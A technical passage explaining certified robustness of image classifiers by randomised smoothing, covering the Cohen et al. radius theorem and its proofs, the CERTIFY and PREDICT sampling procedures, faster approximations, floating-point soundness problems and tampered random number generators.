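Gradient masking is a more serious problem, because CLEVER relies on gradients too. Suppose a defence makes the margin flat almost everywhere, with a sudden drop in a region that fills a hundred-millionth of the ball. All 512,000 sampled points would miss that region about 99.5% of the time, so the slope would look tiny and the score would be very high. If the drop is an actual jump, the theorem does not apply. CLEVER is useful for comparing ordinary networks, where it mostly agrees with strong attacks, but gradient masking could give a new defence a high score, just as it can make a PGD attack fail.

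### What is unproved when every attack fails

Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. The robust accuracy reported for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has held up unusually well, since a much more careful evaluation lowered it by only three points, to 44.04%. That is good evidence of how the network performs against attacks people know how to build, but failed attacks do not logically rule out any robust accuracy between zero and 44.04%.

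A proof can limit how far a robustness figure obtained by attack could be from the true value. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model that had been trained to make its predictions easy to certify. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its designers' own attack left an accuracy of 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. The model also had a verified lower bound, which guarantees that no attack at that budget can take its accuracy below 93.32%. The AutoAttack figure therefore overstates the model's true robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

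## Why does voting under Gaussian noise give a provable radius?

Randomised smoothing classifies an image by the answer a network gives most often across noisy copies of it. A tiny change to the image can only slightly change the share of copies that receive a given answer, even though it can completely change the network's answer for the image itself. So if the leading class is far enough ahead, no small change can make it lose.

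### The vote and the theorem

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any function that assigns a class to an input. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise to the input and returns the class that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation on the right means that each coordinate of η is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level.

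The provable radius is a small multiple of σ because it depends on the noise along the direction of the perturbation, where the standard deviation is only σ. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 1 moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by two standard deviations in that direction. The radius does not grow with the total length of the noise, which is typically about 194 for a 224 × 224 colour image at this σ, while the radii below are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise "drowns out" an adversarial perturbation because it is much larger, but this comparison of lengths is a little misleading.

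The theorem uses the Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ, where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.98. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) = 3.09.

Suppose that f gives its most likely class, A, with probability pA on noisy copies of x, and gives the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ whose ℓ2 length is less than

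R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −Φ⁻¹(pA), so the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). At σ = 0.5, a pA of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, 0.99 gives 1.16 and 0.999 gives 1.55. The radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1. This makes sense because Gaussian noise can reach any point in the input space, so pA can equal 1 only if f returns A almost everywhere.

With more than two classes, the votes against A may be split. If pA is 0.9 and the runner-up gets only 0.05, the radius at σ = 0.5 rises from 0.64 to 0.73. A class can even be certified with less than half the vote. At the same σ, a pA of 0.4 and a pB of 0.3 give a radius of 0.07.

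The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. Users need these bounds because they cannot compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network and have to estimate them from samples.

### The proof for two classes

Fix a perturbation δ, and suppose there are two classes, A and B, and that pA is greater than one half. The smoothed classifier still answers A at x + δ if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The proof uses no information about f except pA, so it has to consider the worst case, which is the base classifier that returns A least often around x + δ among all those that return A with probability pA around x.

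1. **Compare the two clouds.** A noisy image z has one probability density in the cloud around x and another in the cloud around x + δ. Dividing the second by the first gives

   exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio increases as z moves further in that direction.

2. **Find the worst classifier.** Imagine an opponent who designs f. The opponent must label as A a set of images with total probability pA before the shift, and wants that set to have as little probability as possible afterwards. The best strategy is to take the images with the lowest ratios first and stop when their probability reaches pA. This produces a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the boundary is at right angles to δ. Any other set with the same probability before the shift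 must leave out part of this half-space and make up for it with images from outside. Those images have higher ratios, so the exchange increases the probability of A after the shift.

3. **Locate the boundary.** In the direction of δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The half-space therefore has probability pA before the shift if its boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x.

4. **Apply the shift.** The centre of the cloud moves ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary. The probability of A is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

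5. **Solve for one half.** This probability is greater than one half if Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ is positive, which means that ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the worst-case boundary is 0.64 from x. After a perturbation of length 0.5, A still gets at least Φ(0.28), or 61%, of the vote. This guaranteed share falls to 50% at length 0.64 and to 38% at 0.8.

Step 2 is the argument behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart. Here the two distributions are the clouds before and after the shift. The worst base classifier is the one that best detects the shift, answering B when an image looks as if it came from the shifted cloud.

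With more classes, the opponent also chooses where f returns the runner-up. The worst choice is a second half-space on the side δ points toward, whose probability rises from pB to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ) after the shift. A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ, which rearranges to the general formula.

### What it means for the radius to be tight

The probabilities pA and pB alone are enough to certify an ℓ2 ball of radius R but nothing beyond it, because the worst case in the proof is an actual classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that for any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the given pA and pB whose smoothed version changes its answer.

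For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius is exactly the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Suppose f returns the sign of w·x + b. A Gaussian centred at x has more than half of its probability on x's side of the boundary, so smoothing changes none of the predictions. If x lies at a distance D from the boundary, then pA = Φ(D/σ), and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D.

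For a linear classifier, the noise level cancels out of the radius. If D is 0.5, then pA is 0.98 at σ = 0.25 and 0.84 at σ = 0.5, but the radius is 0.5 in both cases. Although the formula multiplies by σ, adding noise increases the radius only if pA falls more slowly than it does for a linear classifier.

For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. Let σ be 1, and let f return −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and +1 everywhere else. At x = 0, noise takes the input outside the interval 54% of the time, so g returns +1. From any other starting point, the noisy input falls outside the interval even more often, so g returns +1 everywhere and no perturbation can change its answer. Yet the certified radius at 0 is only Φ⁻¹(0.54), or about 0.1. Choosing an interval that brings the vote closer to one half makes the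 radius arbitrarily small. The theorem is tight given only pA and pB, but knowing more about f might justify a much larger radius.

### A second proof, from the slope of the vote

The same radius follows from a limit on how quickly the vote can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance s never changes the output by more than L × s. Let p(x) be the probability that f returns a given class on noisy copies of x. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base classifier. Cohen and colleagues credit this result to two groups that published it after the Cohen paper first circulated. Salman and colleagues were one of these groups, and their paper was *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

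The central step, which *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) sets out for σ = 1, is a bound on the gradient of p:

‖∇p(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. To see why, take a unit vector u. The slope of p in that direction is the average of u·η over the noise, counting only the draws on which f returns the class. For a fixed p, this average is largest if f returns the class exactly where u·η is largest, which is once again a half-space. Integrating over that half-space gives φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most 1. For a general σ, rescaling the input makes it 1/σ.

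The bound allows p to change by at most 0.40 per unit of distance when p is 0.5, by 0.18 when p is 0.9, and by 0.03 when p is 0.99. A nearly unanimous vote can therefore change only slowly. Applying Φ⁻¹ to p rescales it so that the limit is the same at every value of p.

The theorem follows because a perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. The two values can become equal only if 2‖δ‖/σ is at least Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), which gives the formula for R.

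This proof shows that smoothing is one of the methods that certify a network by limiting its slope. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that most of them constrain the network's architecture, while smoothing limits the slope by averaging and needs only that f be measurable, a technical condition that any practical classifier meets. The limit depends only on the noise level, so smoothing, unlike CLEVER, does not have to estimate it from samples.

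Besides certifying the winning label, the Lipschitz form can bound the smoothed score itself. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses it for this purpose. The score can be an average of confidence scores between 0 and 1 instead of a share of votes. If a class has a smoothed score of 0.9 at σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.25 can lower it to no less than Φ(1.28 − 0.5) ≈ 0.78.

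More information about the base classifier can improve the limit. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) derives a smaller slope limit for base classifiers whose scores never exceed some r below 1. With r = 0.8 and a smoothed score of 0.5, its formula gives 0.76/σ. This is consistent with the tightness result, which applies when only pA and pB are known.

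### How the bound improved

Researchers had proposed classifying noisy copies of an input as a defence before anyone proved that it worked. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation on a database so that its output reveals little about any one record. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records.

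Suppose the noise is large enough that, for any perturbation up to a chosen length, the probability of any set of outputs before the change is at most e^β times its probability after the change, plus γ, and the same holds in reverse. (Privacy researchers write ε and δ for β and γ.) The leading class then keeps a score of at least (pA − γ)/e^β, and the runner-up gets at most e^β pB + γ. The leader is certain to stay ahead if

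pA > e^(2β) pB + (1 + e^β)γ

A standard result from the privacy literature gives the amount of Gaussian noise needed for each β and γ, but it holds only for β up to 1, so even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius of more than about 0.57σ.

The privacy argument allows more flexibility in where the noise is added. Any computation on a private output remains private, so designers can add the noise after the network's first layer instead of to the image, provided they can limit how much that layer magnifies a change. Lecuyer and colleagues also added noise inside a small separate network placed in front of a large pretrained one, so they didn't have to retrain the large one from scratch.

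Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are and has an adjustable order α greater than 1. Given pA and pB, they calculated the smallest divergence between two vote distributions that can change the winner. The divergence between the clouds around x and x + δ is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²), and passing both clouds through f cannot increase it. A must therefore still win if the clouds' divergence is below that minimum. The user then picks the α that gives the largest radius. This method removed the ceiling, but it loses information because the divergence reduces the difference between the clouds to one number for each α. Cohen and colleagues avoided that loss by using the density ratio at every point.

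For σ = 0.5 and two classes, the three formulas give these radii:

| pA | Differential privacy | Rényi divergence | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

All three columns describe the same smoothed classifier and differ only in the proof. Most of the gain came from dropping the privacy inequality, and the final step added about a fifth to a quarter. Because the bound in the last column is tight, a larger radius now requires a more decisive vote, more information about the base classifier or a different kind of noise.

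### Errors under noise and adversarial examples

The theorem derives robustness against an attacker from accuracy under random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues studied the same relationship in unsmoothed networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019).

If a classifier's errors near an image fill a half-space, and noise of level σ causes an error with probability μ, then the nearest error lies at a distance of

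d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

This is the two-class radius again, with pA = 1 − μ. If the boundary is flat, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The noise typically has a length of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the nearest error is more than twenty times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

To test whether real networks behave this way, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which a network had a 1% error rate on noisy copies of each test image. They compared this with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most images in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the two were related roughly as they would be for a flat boundary. They concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than we should expect from the networks' errors under noise. But PGD can miss closer errors, so the nearest ones may be closer than the formula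 predicts.

One of their examples shows how large the discrepancy can be. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an image that the network labelled as an indri at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies as an indri.

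Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the boundary. If noise causes errors with probability μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the errors fill a half-space. In their tests, five networks came close to this limit.

Comparing the inequality with the smoothing theorem helps explain why voting works. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, an attacker who could see every noisy copy and move each one separately by up to 0.23 could turn at least half of them into errors. An attacker on the smoothed classifier has to choose one perturbation before the noise is drawn, and it moves every copy by the same amount in the same direction. If that perturbation is shorter than 0.23, fewer than half of the copies will be errors. Both limits are reached when the errors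 fill a half-space, so the same formula gives the first attacker's minimum success rate and the second's maximum.

The link also provides a way to check defences that takes little computation. Ford and colleagues tested six published ImageNet defences that had only disabled gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none made the network more accurate under Gaussian noise. However, a sound defence can also fail this check. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted small perturbations but did no better under noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that is far from flat.

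Adversarial examples can still differ from ordinary test errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. The remaining test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images hard, while adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training with Gaussian noise removed most of the adversarial errors, and most of the rest were close to the true boundary. This fits the view that errors on noisy images matter more than errors on clean ones.

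Smoothing replaces the problem of resisting an attacker with that of classifying noisy images, which is easier but still far from solved. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise at σ = 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean test images.

### The base classifier remains vulnerable

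The theorem's guarantee covers g but not f. In the one-dimensional example above, f returns −1 at x = 0, while g returns +1 everywhere.

High dimension makes the difference more extreme. With σ = 0.5, almost every noisy copy of a 224 × 224 image is at a distance of about 194 from the original. The base classifier could give the wrong answer on the original and on every image within a distance of 1, and pA would hardly change, because noisy copies almost never land that close. The smoothed classifier could still have a certified radius of 1 around an image that the base classifier gets wrong.

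An attacker who faces the base classifier directly can therefore use PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack as before. Base classifiers for smoothing are normally trained on noisy images, which can make them somewhat harder to fool, but the certificate does not measure this. Li and colleagues stress that their defence depends on adding noise when the classifier is used, and do not claim that their training with noise is enough to make a classifier robust.

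Within the certified radius, only the result of the vote is guaranteed to stay the same. If pA is 0.9, the base classifier gets a single noisy copy wrong 10% of the time without any attack, and a perturbation just inside the radius can raise that to almost 50%.

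## How is a certificate computed, and when does the computation fail?

The smoothing theorem requires pA, the leading class's probability under noise. A program estimates pA by running the neural network on many noisy copies of the image and counting how often it predicts each class. This takes a lot of computation and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The certificate also relies on the computer adding the noise exactly as the theorem assumes, which standard software does not quite do.

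### From a count of votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY. It takes two sample sizes and an error rate, which they normally set to n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

1. Run the base classifier on n₀ noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class, A, as the candidate.
2. Draw n new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
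4. If the bound is above one half, return A with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The procedure uses the first batch only to choose a candidate class. If it chooses the wrong class, that class will rarely win more than half of the second batch, so the procedure will usually abstain. Using one batch for both steps would be a mistake, because the leading class's share of that batch tends to be higher than its true probability. For example, if two classes each have a true probability of one half, a class chosen beforehand gets a false certificate with probability at most α, but whichever class leads the batch gets one with probability up to 2α.

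Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard result from 1934. If A gets k of the n votes, the bound is the value of p that satisfies

P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) = α

If a class's true probability were below the lower bound, it would get k or more of the n votes with probability less than α. When all n votes go to A, the probability of that result is pⁿ, where p is A's true probability, and setting pⁿ equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n). With the usual settings this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 3.81σ for any image, even if the base classifier returns A everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

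For σ = 0.5, the procedure gives these results:

| Votes for A out of 100,000 | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius | Radius if pA equalled the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 | Unlimited |
| 99,900 | 0.99865 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| 90,000 | 0.8970 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 60,000 | 0.5952 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 50,400 | 0.4991 | None (abstains) | 0.005 |

Estimating the vote from samples reduces the certified radius only slightly, unless the vote is nearly unanimous or nearly tied. The largest radius that can be certified grows slowly with the number of samples, from 2.46σ for 1,000 samples to 3.20σ for 10,000 and 4.35σ for a million. Cohen and colleagues say that 4σ needs roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000, and 5σ would need about 24 million.

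CERTIFY also treats every vote against A as a vote for a single rival. This is safe, but when those votes are split among several classes, the certified radius is smaller than the theorem allows. It also means that a class with less than half of the vote gets no certificate.

### What the error rate covers

The error rate α limits the chance that one run of CERTIFY on one image returns a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer can change. This chance comes from the random noise, so the limit holds for every image and every attack within the radius.

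Each certificate has a probability of at most α of being false, so certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 produces up to 10 false certificates on average. The true number is probably smaller, because overestimating pA makes a certificate false only if the smoothed classifier is vulnerable very close to the radius that the theorem guarantees. Ten false certificates would also change certified accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues therefore report the uncorrected figure, which they call approximate certified accuracy.

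A user can't tell whether a particular certificate is false. To keep the chance of any false certificate among 10,000 images below 0.1%, the user can set α to 0.001/10,000, or 10⁻⁷. This lowers the cap on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. But α limits the error probability of each run separately, so rerunning the procedure and keeping the best result raises the chance of a false certificate. With α = 0.001 and 1,000 runs on one image, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%.

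### Predicting without certifying

A system that needs only a label can use PREDICT, which takes less computation. It classifies n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the two leading classes. A two-sided binomial test then gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of those votes were a fair coin toss between the two classes. PREDICT returns the leading class if that probability is at most α, and abstains otherwise. The chance that it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer is at most α.

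With two classes, 100 samples and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class only if it gets at least 67 votes, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Each prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds.

An attacker can exploit abstention without leaving the certified radius. Suppose σ is 0.5 and pA is 0.9, so the radius is 0.64. In the worst case the theorem allows, a perturbation of length 0.63 lowers A's share of the vote from 90% to 50.9%. A is still the smoothed classifier's true answer, so the certificate is correct. But with 100 samples, PREDICT would abstain on a vote this close more than 99% of the time. The attacker may benefit if the system passes such images to a person or to an undefended network.

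Cohen and colleagues point out that a variant of the theorem could certify a radius within which A stays ahead by a chosen margin. With two classes, the argument of the original proof gives the formula directly. To keep A's share at or above ½ + m, the perturbation must be no longer than

σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(½ + m))

The margin needed depends on how many samples PREDICT uses. With 100 samples, A needs about 77% of the vote for PREDICT to return it at least 99% of the time, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.64 to 0.27. With 10,000 samples, 53% is enough, and the radius falls only to 0.60.

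### Cutting the cost

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that speed, 50,000 ImageNet images would take 64 days, and they certified a sample of 500. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal complain in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) that most later refinements of smoothing add computation. Compressing the network makes each pass faster, but the compressed network is a different base classifier, so certificates for the original do not apply to it.

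Stopping the sampling early saves time, and it doesn't weaken the guarantee if the program uses a confidence sequence, whose bounds are all correct at once with probability 1 − α. Recomputing the Clopper–Pearson bound after every vote and stopping when the result is favourable would produce errors more often than α. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a confidence-sequence method that Václav Voráček published in 2024. The method took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 25 seconds per ImageNet image, while the standard procedure took 9.8 and 124 seconds for almost the same certified accuracy.

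### Replacing the votes with an approximation

Lin and colleagues propose a more radical saving, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which does not run the network on noisy images at all.

1. Run the network once on the clean image and record the features that enter its last layer.
2. Compute how fast each feature changes with each pixel, and assume that the features respond linearly to noise.
3. Treat the logits as normally distributed around their clean values, with a spread that depends on σ, on the rates from step 2 and on uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
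4. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of numbers that add up to one. The formula for this step is the Laplace bridge.
5. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often A has the highest probability, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius formula to that count.

Sampling from a Dirichlet distribution takes almost no computation compared with running a network. The method took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, it reduced the time for one small network from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

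This does not preserve smoothing's formal guarantee, although Lin and colleagues claim that it does. The Clopper–Pearson bound in step 5 covers only the error from drawing a finite number of Dirichlet samples. A valid certificate needs a lower bound on how often the base classifier returns A under noise, and the method does not limit how far the Dirichlet figure can exceed that true frequency.

They prove a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the Dirichlet distribution and the normal approximation from step 3. The limit therefore leaves out the error from assuming linearity in step 2. It also requires the logits to vary little, and it contains a constant that the method never computes or subtracts from the bound. Linearity is a poor assumption at these noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length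 of 28, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that a network's gradient changes drastically even between an image and a nearby adversarial example.

The paper's own results suggest that the error is enormous. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, it reports these certified accuracies:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% |

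With 100,000 votes, direct sampling measures pA to within about half a percentage point. So for most of these images, the correct class's true share of the vote is below one half, yet Laplace-Bridged Smoothing puts its lower bound on that share above one half.

The smoothing theorem gives no radius for a classifier that returns the top class of the Dirichlet distribution, because that classifier's answer comes from one pass over the unmodified image. Undefended networks usually have adversarial examples much closer than 0.5, as the Carlini–Wagner attack showed on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues criticise a rival method, which trains a second network to predict the vote counts, for having no formal guarantee. Their own method has none either, so its radii are best read as estimates, like CLEVER scores.

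### A guarantee on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, weaken the guarantee openly. Their proxy certificate adds noise to an image once, runs the network once, and approves the image if the score for its label is above a threshold λ. They choose λ in advance, using a few hundred clean images that need no labels:

1. Run the ordinary smoothing certificate on each image at the desired radius r.
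2. Set aside the images that pass, because an approval of one of those would be correct.
3. Choose the lowest λ at which the proxy rarely approves a noisy copy of any image that failed.

Bad images must rarely be approved, even when an attacker alters them to get them through. The smoothing bound gives the limit that the approval rate for unaltered bad images must meet. If the attacker can move each image by up to r = 0.14, the noise level is σ = 0.5 and the target rate is 5%, that limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%. If the rate stays below this limit, the attack can raise it to no more than 5%.

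If x is the clean image, x̃ the attacked one and f(x) the label, the guarantee is

E[ 1{f(x̃) ≠ f(x)} × approve(x̃) ] ≤ α

The first factor is 1 if the attack changes the label and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the proxy accepts the attacked image. The expectation E averages over clean images, sets of calibration images and noise. The proxy limits only this average, whereas an ordinary certificate limits the chance of error for each image separately.

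The difference matters most for unusual inputs. Suppose α is 0.05 and one class makes up 5% of the inputs. A proxy that wrongly approves every attacked image of that class, and makes no other mistakes, still satisfies its guarantee. An ordinary certificate with the same α would be wrong about each of those images at most 5% of the time. Ordinary certificates usually use a smaller α, 0.001.

The limit is on false approvals as a share of all inputs, not of approved inputs. With a 5% limit and a proxy that approves 56% of inputs, false approvals could make up 9% of the approvals. The false-approval rate can also exceed the limit for a particular calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a rate of 5.8% against a target of 5% for a vision transformer at radius 0. The clean inputs also have to come from the same source as the calibration images, so an attacker may alter each image but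 must not influence which images arrive.

In return, the proxy needs much less computation. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a radius of 0.14, the ordinary procedure used 2,000 passes and certified 70% of images, while the proxy used 51 passes, 39 times fewer, and approved 56%. The advertised saving of 1,950 times applies only to the certification step, because 50 of the proxy's passes go to the majority vote that produces the label. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approves only 29% of images, compared with 55% for the ordinary procedure. The proxy can also serve as a filter, so that only the images it rejects go through the ordinary procedure. This raises the approved share to 72% but reduces total computation by a factor of only 2.4. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where some errors are tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets.

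### Rounding errors

The standard procedure is not strictly sound when run in floating-point arithmetic. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier for which the procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the smoothed classifier predicts a different class at a distance of 0.82.

The input is a single number x. The base classifier returns 1 if

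(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise, where a is 210/255. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. But a computer stores a single-precision number with only 24 significant binary digits and rounds after every operation, so the two sides can differ in their last digits. If x is the result of adding noise to a, the equation practically always holds. If x is the result of adding noise to 0, it holds only 46% of the time.

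At σ = 0.5, all 100,000 votes at the point a go to class 1. Voráček and Hein compute a certified radius of 1.26 from a simple bound; the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound would give 1.9. The point 0 is well within either radius of a, but class 1 gets less than half of the vote there.

The theorem's proof depends on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. Rounding reduces that overlap, because some numbers can result from adding noise to one pixel value but not to another. Voráček and Hein found that, for most pixel values, there is another value within two levels from which at least 1% of the noisy results could not have come. This effect is slight for one pixel. But if two CIFAR-10 images differ in this way at half of their 3,072 coordinates, the chance that a noisy copy of one could also have come from the other is 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million. A base classifier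 could therefore, in principle, recognise which image the noise was added to, and its votes on one image would then give almost no information about its votes on the other.

Voráček and Hein use this to construct a classifier that sorts 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two groups of classes without error. The standard procedure certifies every image at a radius of 3, yet every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Ordinary linear layers and ReLU units are enough to build such a classifier. A dishonest company could hide one inside a normal network, so that it determined the output only near the images of a known test set.

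There is much less evidence that rounding causes false certificates for networks that were not designed to exploit it. When Voráček and Hein compared the standard procedure with a repaired one on ordinary smoothed classifiers, the certified accuracies were almost identical (for example, 60.2% and 60.0% at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5).

Their repair makes rounding part of the base classifier. The classifier rounds each pixel of the noisy image to the nearest whole intensity level, which may be below 0 or above 255, before passing the image to the network. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier. But adding noise in the usual way and then rounding would still rely on the software's normally distributed random numbers, which have their own rounding errors.

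The repaired procedure therefore draws the rounded noise directly. Each whole number of levels has a known probability, the area under the bell curve between its two rounding limits. The program calculates these limits precisely enough to be sure of them, draws a random 64-bit integer, and looks up the whole number of levels it corresponds to. It adds this number to the pixel's original level without any rounding. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet-sized image, the chance that the finite length of the integers affects even one pixel is below four in a million. On the one-number example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which correctly excludes the point at 0.82.

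This adds almost no time if the program reuses the same noise for every image. A CIFAR-10 image then takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. If the program draws new noise for each image, it takes 31.7 seconds. Reusing noise doesn't change the error rate for each image, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise samples could produce many false certificates at once.

### Untrustworthy random numbers

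The repair still depends on a source of fair coin tosses. Computers normally use a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random, and an attacker may be able to tamper with it. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) presents two attacks on smoothing that covertly substitute a different noise distribution. The altered generators still pass the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute, at the tests' default settings, and the paper argues that the standards need updating.

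For example, if the certificate assumes σ = 0.5 but the generator supplies noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, every certified radius is twice as large as the theorem justifies. You could not detect this error from the vote count, because less noise just makes the votes agree more.

The noise also has to be unpredictable. In the threat model of Zargarbashi and colleagues, the system draws new noise for each query, and the attacker chooses the perturbation without knowing it. The error rate α is guaranteed only if the image does not depend on the noise. An attacker who knew the noise could search for an image on which those particular samples give a misleading vote. Reusing one set of noise is therefore safe for measuring certified accuracy on a fixed test set, but risky in a deployed system where an attacker might learn it.

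## How much accuracy can be certified?

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. By 2022, the best figures had reached 71% and 23%, mainly because researchers found better ways to make a base classifier recognise noisy images.

### Why more noise costs accuracy

Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the base classifier and tried three noise levels, drawing their usual 100,000 samples per image. The table gives the certified accuracy at each radius. The value at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images.

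| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

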